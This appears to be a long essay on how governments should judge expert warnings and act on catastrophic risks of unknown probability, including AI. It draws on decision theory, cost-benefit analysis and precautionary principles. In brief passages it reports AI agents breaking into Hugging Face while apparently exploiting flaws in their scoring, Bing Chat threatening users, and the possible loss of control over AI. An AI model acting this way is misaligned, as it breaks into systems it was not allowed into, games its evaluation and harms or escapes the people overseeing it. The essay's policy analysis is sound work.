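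Unlike tobacco executives, the leaders of AI companies often talk about catastrophe themselves. Some critics argue that commercial interest inflates these warnings. Transformer uses the term "safety-washing" for executives who warn that powerful AI could be disastrous, then present their own company as the responsible one that must build it first. The 2023 *Nature* editorial suggested that fear of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

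The same companies can play down more specific problems. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications, and that most feedback from outside the research team was about appearances. A former researcher there said claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than discussion of its downsides. These accounts concern one company, and at least one speaker was anonymous. Still, they suggest that a chief executive's remarks about the end of the world reveal little about whether the company is frank about its own products, and that an unpublished test result would reveal more.

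### How an outsider can weigh the experts

Officials usually can't judge the science for themselves, and if they could, they wouldn't need the experts. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered their position in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He proposed five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when two experts disagree:

- the arguments each expert gives, including how well they answer the other's objections
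- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including the institutions that award qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their past record

An expert's track record is the best of these when it exists. In Goldman's example, someone who can't follow the astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens at the predicted time. Track records don't help much with human extinction, for the reasons already given. Qualifications help to exclude people who know nothing about the subject, but well-qualified scientists disagree about AI. Evidence of bias is most useful when only one side has a motive to mislead, but with AI both may. One expert may depend on a funder who worries about catastrophe, and another may own shares in the company building the system.

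An official who can't check a technical claim may still judge the experts' arguments by noticing that one expert replies to every objection while the other changes the subject. But some people are better debaters, so written exchanges with time to prepare are a fairer test than a public hearing.

Goldman showed that agreement among experts can add almost no evidence if they didn't judge the matter independently, so counting the experts on each side can't always replace judging their arguments. Suppose the experts do judge independently, and each is three times as likely to endorse a warning if the danger is real as if it isn't. A regulator who starts with a 10% belief in the danger has odds of 1 to 9. One endorsement raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. A second raises them to 9 to 9, or 50%, and after five the regulator should be about 96% sure.

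But suppose the other four experts always repeat whatever the first one says. They would have endorsed the warning whether or not the danger was real, so their endorsements carry no information and the regulator should stay at 25%. Most communities fall between these cases. If the second expert goes along with the first 95% of the time when the danger is real and 80% of the time when it isn't, the second endorsement moves the regulator from 25% to about 28%. The value of that endorsement depends on how readily the second expert would have objected to a mistake. Two people who trained under the same professor can still be valuable checks on each other if one of them enjoys proving the other wrong.

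This applies to sceptics as well. If a thousand physicists dismissed cold fusion only because everyone else did, the regulator should treat their verdict much like a single opinion. The Google team's failure to find it counts for more, because those researchers did the experiments and would have liked them to succeed. Similarly, the projections of oil company scientists were especially good evidence of global warming because their employer would have preferred a different answer. A regulator assessing AI could look for a researcher who joined the field unworried and changed her mind after running a test, or someone in the safety community who concluded that a feared danger was small and published the result anyway.

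### The problem with studying Cassandras

Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House before the September 11 attacks, and R. P. Eddy, a former National Security Council official, tried to work out what people who give accurate warnings have in common. Their model in *Warnings* (2017) is Cassandra, the prophetess in Greek myth whose correct predictions of disaster nobody believed. The book looks back at experts who foresaw disasters such as the flooding of New Orleans by Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident, Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and the financial crisis of 2008.

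Clarke and Eddy's criteria concern the warning, the person who gives it, the people who must decide and the critics. Their typical Cassandra is a proven technical expert who relies on data, questions accepted opinion, feels personally responsible for averting the disaster and is often anxious or abrasive. The danger may seem outlandish because nothing like it has happened before. No official clearly has the job of dealing with it, and the critics may attack the warner without addressing the data.

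Some of these criteria help to explain why people ignore a warning, but they don't make the warning more likely to be true. False alarms also sound outlandish, and cranks are often anxious too. The larger problem is that Clarke and Eddy chose their historical cases after the disasters had happened, so they could see how common each trait was among people who had been right, but not among people who had been wrong.

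How well a trait identifies correct warnings depends on how common it is both among people who gave correct warnings and among people who gave false ones. Suppose experts issue 1,000 serious warnings, of which 20 are correct, and a certain trait appears in 90% of the people who gave correct warnings and 60% of those who gave false ones. People with the trait then gave 18 correct warnings and 588 false ones, so a warning from one of them has an 18 in 606 chance of being correct, or about 3%, compared with 2% for any warning. If the trait were present in only 5% of the false cases, the chance would be about 27%. An official can't find out which of these is closer to the truth by interviewing only people whose warnings were correct.

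Paul Ehrlich would have met several of the criteria in 1968. He was a scientist, he cited population figures, he felt a duty to speak out and he was plainly alarmed. The same difficulty arises with Meredith Whitney, a financial analyst and one of the book's own Cassandras. She correctly warned about the condition of American banks in 2007. In late 2010, with the same traits and a better reputation, she predicted that dozens of American cities and counties would soon default on their debts, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, but nothing on that scale happened.

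Clarke and Eddy also applied their criteria to dangers that hadn't yet arrived, including pandemics and AI. Covid-19 came less than three years later, which counts somewhat in their favour, although many public-health experts had been expecting a pandemic for years. A proper test would need many more cases. Researchers could collect every serious warning that scientists published in a given year, score each one before anyone knew the outcome, and return to the list a decade or two later. They would have to include the warnings that everyone had forgotten by then, since those are most likely to have been false alarms.

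## What should a regulator do when the probability is tiny or unknown?

An official who can't tell which warnings are correct still has to decide how much to spend responding to them. Break-even analysis can help. The official works out the smallest reduction in risk that would justify a measure's cost, then asks whether the measure could plausibly achieve it.

To do this calculation, a regulator has to put a price on the loss. American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in their own chance of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives that figure for analyses with a base year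 of 2025. Agencies don't all use the same value, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites objections to a Consumer Product Safety Commission proposal to double the value for children.

Suppose the official counts only American deaths. At $14.2 million each, the lives of 340 million people are worth about $4.8 quadrillion (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion). A $1 billion measure then breaks even if it reduces the chance of extinction by about 0.21 in a million. A $10 trillion measure, about a third of a year's American output, has to reduce the chance by about 0.21 percentage points to break even.

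The table shows what share of the risk each measure would have to remove. The 3% and 0.38% are the median forecasts of the probability of extinction from AI by experts and superforecasters, respectively, in the 2022 tournament.

| Cost of measure | Reduction needed | Share of a 3% risk | Share of a 0.38% risk | Share of a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.21 in a million | 0.0007% | 0.005% | 21% |
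| $100 billion | 21 in a million | 0.07% | 0.5% | more than all of it |
| $10 trillion | 0.21 percentage points | 7% | 55% | more than all of it |

The experts and superforecasters could both support the $1 billion measure, provided it works. They might well disagree about the $10 trillion one. If it would remove a fifth of the risk, it is worth the money at the experts' estimate of 3% but not at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%.

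It is hard to check whether such a rule works, because nobody could observe a reduction of 0.21 in a million. Suppose a $1 billion rule has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, perhaps by driving developers abroad. The expected reduction is 0.2 in a million, slightly less than the 0.21 needed to break even. For cheap measures, officials should worry more about whether the measure could backfire than about the exact probability of catastrophe.

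The table also gives a death in fifty years the same weight as a death today. If the official discounts future losses at 3% a year, a loss fifty years away counts for less than a quarter as much, and every required reduction is more than four times larger.

Break-even analysis can work without probabilities if the outcomes have known limits. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, gives an example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the rule is worth having wherever the benefits fall in that range. But if a technology brings $900 million in benefits and its possible harms range from nothing to extinction, the method gives no answer.

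One old suggestion is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the chance of catastrophe does depend on how the possibilities are divided. If they are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", the chance of catastrophe is 50%. Dividing the catastrophes into those that begin with a cyberattack and those that don't makes three possibilities, which raises the chance to 67% without any new evidence.

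### Can anyone price the loss of everybody?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones sets the value of a statistical life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per head in the United States. He compares this with Covid-19, when the country gave up about 4% of GDP while facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In an interview with Stanford GSB (2026), he said that people don't have to believe the probability is 90% before they act.

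That part of the argument is simple and hard to dispute, but his model of how much to spend is less convincing. In its baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP a year, even if future generations are given no weight.

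The model in the March 2025 draft seems to mistakenly count the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP, or roughly $134,000 per person, and in the model this lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person. If all ten years of costs are included, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only if the risk for the decade is above about 2.4%.

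This doesn't mean that governments should spend nothing. The zero follows from Jones's assumption, chosen for illustration, that spending a year's entire output would remove only a quarter of the risk. If the first few billion dollars would remove much more risk per dollar, they could be well worth spending. The result depends at least as much on how effective the spending is as on the probability of catastrophe.

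In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the Yale economist Judith Chevalier accepts Jones's view that society should invest heavily, but questions how he prices extinction. He has to assume, she notes, that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of all the individual deaths. Spending on asteroid defence suggests a much lower price. She roughly estimates that the United States spent up to $3 billion to reduce the chance of losing its population to an asteroid by 12 in a million over ten years. That is about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model.

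Spending on asteroid defence may be low because people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths, or because they find small probabilities hard to understand. Chevalier also points out that a country that deflects an asteroid pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to foreigners. In a survey she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence at all, so the low spending probably reflects inattention and free riding more than a considered judgment about extinction.

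Some writers would account for people's apparent indifference to tiny risks when putting a monetary value on a life. Richard Posner, an American judge who wrote a book about catastrophes, valued a life less when the threat to it was very improbable, because the amount people will pay to avoid a risk doesn't seem to rise in proportion to the risk. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a study of the legal fight over the Large Hadron Collider, objects that a life is worth the same however unlikely the death. It argues that officials use cost-benefit analysis partly to protect their decisions from this kind of irrationality. The objection seems right for a regulator who has time to do the calculations.

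A regulator considering a rule or a ban also has to weigh the benefits that people would lose, which can be just as hard to estimate. According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the legal scholar John McGinnis thinks there is an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now, because regulation would obstruct extraordinary benefits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, assumes that AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year, yet finds in its baseline case that AI is worth developing only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. Even the superforecasters' estimate is above that limit, although it covers the whole period to 2100. But in earlier work Jones found that much larger risks could be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer.

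### Tails that dominate the calculation

The break-even example limits the loss to $4.8 quadrillion. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some dangers, such as climate change, the choice of a limit may largely determine the answer. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he used 22 studies and a rough allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils to estimate a 5% chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, if governments tightened their policies only gradually. He called these figures "unbelievably crude", but his theoretical argument didn't depend on them.

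That argument is about fat tails. In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the bell-shaped normal curve, extreme outcomes quickly become so improbable that an analyst can ignore them. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability falls more slowly. Suppose scientists know that an outcome follows a normal curve but must estimate its width from limited observations. The true curve may be wider than their estimate, so they should give extreme outcomes more probability than the estimated curve does. Once they allow for every possible width, the tail becomes fat. More observations make it thinner, but no finite number makes it as thin as the normal curve's.

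A fat tail can make the expected loss infinite if harm grows faster than probability shrinks. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who was Weitzman's main critic, gives a simplified version in Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. Let *c* be the amount people have to consume. Their welfare is proportional to −*c*^(1 − α), where α is a number above 1 that measures how much they dislike risk. As *c* approaches zero, welfare falls without limit. Near zero, the probability density of *c* is proportional to *c*^*k*, and a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. The expected loss is finite only if

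α < *k* + 2.

To see why, sort the disasters into bands, each leaving people ten times poorer than the band before. Every band is 10^(*k* + 1) times less probable than the previous one and 10^(α − 1) times as bad. Nordhaus's two numerical cases then work out like this:

| *k* | α | Each band is rarer by a factor of | Each band is worse by a factor of | Expected loss from each band | Total expected loss |
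|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 316 | 32 | a tenth of the previous band's | finite |
| 1 | 3.5 | 100 | 316 | about three times the previous band's | infinite |

In the second case, the total keeps growing as an analyst includes ever more remote disasters. Weitzman called his more general result the "dismal theorem". He avoided an infinite answer by putting a finite price on the end of civilisation, much like the value of a statistical life. He then showed that as this price rises, the amount worth giving up today for a little more consumption in the future grows without limit.

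Nordhaus objected to both assumptions that produce the infinity. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, a society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. No society behaves like that, and it is hard to see why one should. He also thought the tails weren't as fat as the theorem requires. Evidence from ancient climates puts an upper limit on how strongly the Earth responds to greenhouse gases, and the historical record of economic collapses doesn't show such a fat tail. He concluded that nobody had yet found evidence that the theorem's conditions hold.

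He also pointed out that Weitzman's theorem contains no policies. An infinite expected loss gives a government no reason to spend money unless the spending reduces the loss. If no policy could stop the worst asteroids, they should have no effect on the budget for asteroid defence.

Weitzman had anticipated the complaint about infinities. An analyst can remove them by limiting the harm or cutting off the tail, but the answer may then be a huge number that depends on where the analyst made the cut. Weitzman (2011) later told critics that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technical details. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues worked out which descriptions of welfare avoid the problem, and found that a climate model with the common formula used above is fragile when its tails are heavy. The Intercept reported that the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Nicholas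 Stern and Charlotte Taylor have since criticised models like Nordhaus's for failing to capture extreme risk.

Nordhaus is right that the theorem can't justify unlimited spending, but a calculation based on middling outcomes can miss most of the expected loss, as Weitzman argues. Nordhaus describes a test that can help a regulator tell whether very rare events make the calculation unreliable. Suppose a building code is based on earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and so requires houses to be 100 metres from a fault. The analyst repeats the calculation for events with a chance of 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on. If the recommended distance levels off, the calculation can handle the rarer events. If it goes from 200 metres to 400 and then 1,000, the recommendation depends on where the analyst stops, and the analyst should disclose that.

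### Pascal's mugging

Expected value can also give too much power to people who invent disasters. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, promising an enormous reward the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him but gives the promise some chance of being true, so the mugger only has to offer a reward large enough to make up for the low probability.

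An official could face the same trick. Someone claims that a new dye will prevent the existence of 10²⁰ future people unless the government spends $1 trillion to stop it. The official thinks the chance is one in 10¹⁵. At $14.2 million per life, the expected loss is about $1.4 trillion, so by this calculation the government should pay. If the official lowers the probability, the claimant can raise the number of people.

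One answer is to limit how much any loss can count. If only living Americans count, no danger with a probability below one in 4.8 million can justify a $1 billion measure. But an official who applies this limit won't distinguish between a disaster that kills everyone and one that also destroys a great future. The limit would also make some proposed safety standards look excessive. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers requiring that an experiment's chance of causing catastrophe be far below 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and concedes that some cost-benefit analyses would find this too strict. If each of the eight billion people now living is valued at $14.2 million, eliminating a 10⁻¹⁵ annual risk of killing them all is worth about $114 a year.

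Another answer is that regulators should assign a lower probability to a prediction as its claimed stakes rise. Anyone can inflate the number of victims, so a larger number isn't evidence for the prediction and often counts against it. This is sensible, but it stops the expected harm from growing only if the probability falls at least as fast as the number of victims rises, and it isn't clear why it always would.

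Officials could instead ignore every probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. This rule is easy to apply but gives bad results when small risks add up. Suppose 10,000 laboratories each have a one in two million chance of starting a pandemic in a given year. An official who examines them one at a time will ignore them all, although together they have a 0.5% chance of starting one that year.

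In practice, the best answer may be to ask what evidence makes the invented disaster more likely than its opposite. Banning the dye could also, by some unknown route, prevent 10²⁰ people from existing. Without a reason to think either story more likely, the two cancel, as do the imagined dangers of dropping a pencil and of not dropping it. Whoever predicts the disaster then has to supply evidence about the dye, however large the disaster would be.

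Critics sometimes call all concern about extinction a Pascal's mugging, which may be fair when the argument depends on trillions of future people and a minute probability. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to concern for the far future, but think such arguments "overshoot" because they would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. They recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead. Using published estimates of the risks from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, they put the average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. That estimate may be far too high, but an official would need evidence to reject it, because a 1% risk is much too large to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging.

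### Choosing the least bad worst outcome

Some rules avoid probabilities altogether. Under maximin, a regulator compares the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein reproduces an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner:

| Option | Better outcome | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | You receive $100 | Someone shoots you |
| B | You receive $50 | You get a slap on the wrist |

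Maximin selects B. Gardiner assumes you know nothing about the probabilities. If you knew that A carried only a one-in-ten-million chance of being shot, and that B nearly always led to the slap, you might prefer A.

The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it reasonable only in special cases where nobody can assign reliable probabilities, the chooser cares very little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and the other options have outcomes that a person could hardly accept. Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle and added that the feared outcome must be "realistic". He thought climate change and genetically modified crops were good candidates for this principle.

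The condition about gains is the hardest to satisfy. Gardiner considered it met for climate change because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein replies that such a policy could raise energy prices enough to cause unemployment and poverty, which most people care about. Whether the grass-killing bacterium meets the condition may depend on the country. A country with plenty of grain might give up the extra wheat without much regret, but a country where people are hungry could not.

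The requirement of realism is also awkward, because dismissing an outcome as unrealistic means judging it to be very improbable. Maximin therefore still depends on rough probabilities. But it needs the requirement. Otherwise, the man with the story about the dye would only have to describe a disaster worse than anything that could happen under the other option, and it wouldn't have to be large enough to outweigh the official's doubts.

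Sunstein's view of maximin has become more qualified over time. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2005) suggested that regulators facing catastrophic risks of unknown probability might do best to follow it. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defended the principle of that name, which says that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He gave two supporting reasons that don't depend on the probabilities being unknown. People sometimes fail to appreciate how much a catastrophic loss adds to expected value, and politicians put off measures whose costs come now and whose benefits come much later.

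By 2020 Sunstein was calling maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though still attractive in a few circumstances set out in *Maximin* (Sunstein 2020), including Knightian uncertainty. In 2024 he identified three problems that can arise even under such uncertainty. Eliminating the worst case may impose high costs and risks, destroy large benefits or potential "miracles", or create new dangers whose probability is also unknown.

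He illustrates the problem of lost benefits with a technology that might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million. If a ban brings no gain or loss, a regulator following maximin would ban the technology, because losing $10 million is worse than losing nothing. A society that spends heavily to eliminate each of a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability might also have nothing left to spend on an extremely bad outcome with a 90% chance of happening.

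Sunstein also defends maximin against the common complaint that it makes sense only for people who are infinitely averse to risk. That complaint assumes the chooser knows the probabilities and disregards them. Some economists, including Milton Friedman, deny that anyone is ever completely ignorant of the probabilities, arguing that every choice reveals a subjective probability. Sunstein replies that his dogs also make choices about strangers and mysterious noises, yet still face uncertainty. But he accepts that complete ignorance is rare in regulation. Officials can often give at least a range for a risk, such as 1% to 5%, and the break-even method may then be enough.

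Regulators can still make a rough comparison without exact probabilities. Sunstein would ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what society would lose by preventing it. Strong precautions are reasonable when the worst case is far worse than the others and the loss from preventing it is modest. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* adds that opponents of precautionary AI rules sometimes rely on Sunstein's work, even though he accepts precautions against catastrophes of unknown probability. In such cases, he would have regulators find the cheapest way to provide the protection, without first requiring proof that its benefits exceed its costs.

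### Knowing how a disaster would happen

Gardiner's word "realistic" needs a test, and the philosopher Henry Shue offers one in *Deadly Delays, Saving Opportunities* (2010). He argues that people should act promptly against a possible massive loss, even if nobody can estimate its probability precisely, when they understand how it would happen and the conditions for it are building up. The cost of acting must also be reasonable, given the size of the loss and other important demands on resources.

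Climate change is his main case. Physicists understand how carbon dioxide traps heat, and the amount in the air is rising. An official can act on that without deciding whether the chance of 10°C of warming is 5% or 0.5%. The black holes that critics feared from the Large Hadron Collider fail the test because known physics gave reason to doubt the mechanism. The bacterium probably fails too, unless somebody finds a mutation that would let it attack every kind of grass.

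One advantage of Shue's test is that evidence can settle much of it. But people can understand a mechanism and still be misled if they overlook something that works against it. Paul Ehrlich's famine forecast relied on a mechanism anyone could understand, but he underestimated the new varieties of wheat and rice. Shue's condition about cost would still have counted against ending food aid to India.

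Shue's test supports rules against unauthorised behaviour by AI agents much more strongly than it supports measures that make sense only if extinction is likely. Researchers understand fairly well how a system can learn to exploit flaws in its scoring, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been attempting something of that kind. Systems are also becoming more capable, so some of the conditions are building up. But nobody understands in similar detail how such behaviour would lead to humanity permanently losing control.

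### When the precaution is dangerous too

Precautions can carry catastrophic risks of their own. In 1994, the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that the ability to steer asteroids away from the Earth could also let someone steer one towards it. Chevalier similarly worries that if the United States restricts AI development, poorer countries with more to gain from rapid growth might deliberately take greater risks.

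Maximin can't resolve such cases. Suppose the worst outcome is human extinction whether a technology is allowed or banned, perhaps because a ban could lead a less careful country to build it or prevent a cure for some future plague. The worst outcomes are then equally bad, so the rule favours neither option. A critic can produce this tie for almost any precaution by inventing a chain of events that leads from the precaution to extinction.

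A defender of the precaution can apply the same test of realism to the danger of the technology and the danger of banning it. For the ban, Shue would presumably ask whether people understand how it would lead to extinction and whether the conditions for that are building up. Often only one of the two dangers will pass the test. When both pass, the regulator needs to compare their probabilities, however roughly, and so returns to using expected value.

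### Buying time and losing it

A simple comparison of costs and benefits can leave out the value of delay. If one choice is permanent and the other can be changed later, waiting allows a regulator to learn more before making the permanent one. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value."

Suppose the regulator puts the chance that the bacterium destroys the world's cereals at 0.3%. With the same $100 billion in harvests and $20 trillion loss as before, the expected loss is $60 billion and licensing the bacterium has an expected value of $40 billion. That seems to be a reason to license it at once. But suppose a five-year delay would cost $10 billion in harvests and give scientists time for a study:

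| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| License now | $40 billion |
| Wait five years, and the study reveals nothing | $30 billion |
| Wait five years, and the study is certain to detect any danger | about $90 billion |

Even a poor study would justify the delay if it had more than about a one in six chance of detecting a real danger and never raised a false alarm. The regulator could wait without predicting catastrophe, since there is a 99.7% chance that the bacterium is harmless. If the probability of danger were one in a million, however, even a perfect study would save only about $20 million in expected losses, and the delay would still cost $10 billion. A perfect study is worth the wait only if the probability of danger is above about one in 2,000.

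Jones cites a more general result by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who found that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology if the damage it might do is irreversible. The case for delay depends on people learning something in the meantime. If the only way to learn whether the bacterium spreads is to plant it on a million fields, people will learn little by waiting five years, and farmers will lose harvests they could have had. Delay also achieves less if a company abroad releases the same bacterium the following spring.

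A delay can also leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. Jones cites Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who suggest that if humanity is passing through a dangerous period, faster growth might end it sooner. The estimates that Shulman and Thornley use, 5% per century for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics, add up to about 0.8% per decade. If advanced AI would halve that risk, and all these catastrophes are equally bad, a ten-year delay would have to reduce the danger from AI by more than 0.4 percentage points to make people safer overall. That is about a seventh of the AI risk if it is 3%, and slightly more than all of it if it is 0.38%. An official therefore can't assume that postponing a technology is the cautious choice, although delaying AI would lower both risks if AI made pandemics more likely, as many of the same analysts fear.

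Postponing a rule differs from postponing a license. The bacterium stays in the laboratory while a regulator considers whether to license it, but if a government puts off a decision about carbon dioxide, power stations keep emitting it, and much of the gas will stay in the air for centuries. Sunstein quotes federal guidance that suggested deferring a decision when data are missing but warned that delay also has costs. He adds that agencies usually can't calculate those costs because they lack the same information that made them want to wait.

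A regulator of AI can face both kinds of delay at once. A company that keeps a model on its own computers can withdraw it after somebody discovers a danger. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. To get more evidence about whether publication is safe, a government must act before the company publishes.

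## How much evidence should be needed before a government acts?

Governments that must decide before a company publishes a model's weights or a laboratory releases an organism will have incomplete evidence. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how much evidence is enough, and courts have had to decide this in cases about leaded petrol, benzene, antibiotics and microscopic black holes.

### Proof and the cost of being wrong

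In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People would want to be very sure that a drug didn't contain a lethal dose of poison, but could accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles wasn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

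Criminal trials follow the same reasoning. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict only when it is more than about 91% sure. For the grass-killing bacterium the costs run the other way, because missing a real danger would be far worse than a false alarm. The table adds a third, equally invented measure to the ban and the safeguards:

| Measure | Cost | Loss it prevents if the danger is real | Worth its cost above a probability of |
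|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | $100 billion | $20 trillion | one in 200 |
| Safeguards | $2 billion | $10 trillion | one in 5,000 |
| Duty to publish test results | $10 million | $200 billion | one in 20,000 |

Evidence that is too weak to justify a ban can still be strong enough to justify a duty to publish, so calling a danger "proven" or "unproven" doesn't help much without naming the policy in question. A government should act at a lower probability when the stakes are high, but an analyst who also raises the estimated probability because of the stakes counts the size of the catastrophe twice.

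Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists make such choices long before they accept or reject a hypothesis. One of her examples was research on dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times disagreed about how many showed tumours. A pathologist who calls every borderline slide cancerous will raise more false alarms, but miss fewer real dangers, than one who calls them all healthy.

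The size of a test matters too. Suppose a chemical causes cancer in one in 100 animals. A laboratory that tests it on 50 animals has about a 60% chance of seeing no cancers from it, and can then truthfully report that it found no evidence of harm.

Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever is responsible for it. Rudner had anticipated this objection, and replied that a scientist who reports a probability still accepts that the probability is right. Jeffrey's division of labour seems right as an aim, since voters can remove officials but not scientists. Douglas's slides suggest that nobody can follow it completely, but scientists can at least report how many cases were borderline and how classifying them the other way would change the result.

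### Does a prediction count as evidence?

In medicine, "evidence-based" policy often means policy that rests on randomised trials. Bommasani and colleagues thought the science of AI was too immature for that standard, so in the California report they accepted any systematic analysis as evidence, including simulations, historical comparisons and theoretical prediction. They argued that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

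The historical record supports that example. By 1939 physicists had split uranium atoms and found that each split released extra neutrons, which could split more atoms. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran a controlled chain reaction. The designers of the uranium bomb were so confident that the United States dropped it on Hiroshima without first testing a bomb of that type. They were less sure of the plutonium design, so they tested it in New Mexico three weeks before Hiroshima. Scientists at Los Alamos had bet on the size of the test explosion, and their guesses ranged from nothing to 45,000 tons of TNT, while the actual figure was more than 20,000.

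A prediction can be nearly as good as an observation, but the nuclear prediction rested on a tested theory and years of measurements of the parts. Some predictions about AI have a similar basis. Researchers can measure whether a model helps a novice plan the production of a dangerous virus, and such viruses are known to kill people. There are suggestive experiments on the loss of control over a system more capable than its makers, but no comparably tested theory. The nuclear example shows that "it has never happened" is a poor objection to a prediction, but it doesn't justify as much confidence in predictions about AI as physicists had in theirs in 1945.

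Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar distinction among AI risks. They follow the first *International AI Safety Report*, which describes the evidence as clear for harms such as scams and privacy violations, and as growing but unclear for AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts think harm of the second kind is decades away, and others think it could come within months. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to that of older technology such as search engines. This is useful for biological attacks, because a novice using AI can be compared with a novice using a search engine. It is much less useful for loss of control, because no older technology posed that danger, so the marginal risk is the whole risk.

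### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In the 2024 online article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani and sixteen other researchers wrote that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that such a standard leads governments to neglect some risks systematically, because the existing evidence isn't a fair sample of the dangers.

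Only harms that have already happened leave records. Many engineering disasters come after a long run of normal operation, when each uneventful year looks like further proof of safety. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, observed that ideally nobody will ever have evidence of a catastrophe caused by AI.

Companies also hold much of the evidence and choose what to release. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what caused them. Legal advisers warn companies against writing dangers down, because an opposing lawyer might show the document to a jury.

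A third problem is that some effects are hard to measure. Researchers can easily train a language model not to make openly hostile remarks about a group of people, and check that it has stopped. Subtler prejudice in how the model describes people is harder to detect, so a regulator who waits for clear measurements will deal with the open hostility and overlook the subtler prejudice.

Casper and colleagues add that tobacco, oil and other companies have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They ask readers to match three quotations to their sources: a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, a scientist opposing climate action in 1990, and members of Congress opposing SB 1047 in 2024. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but this is weak evidence about AI because the historical examples are both cases where we now know the danger was real. Someone who rightly asked for better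 evidence before ending food aid to India in 1968 would have sounded much the same.

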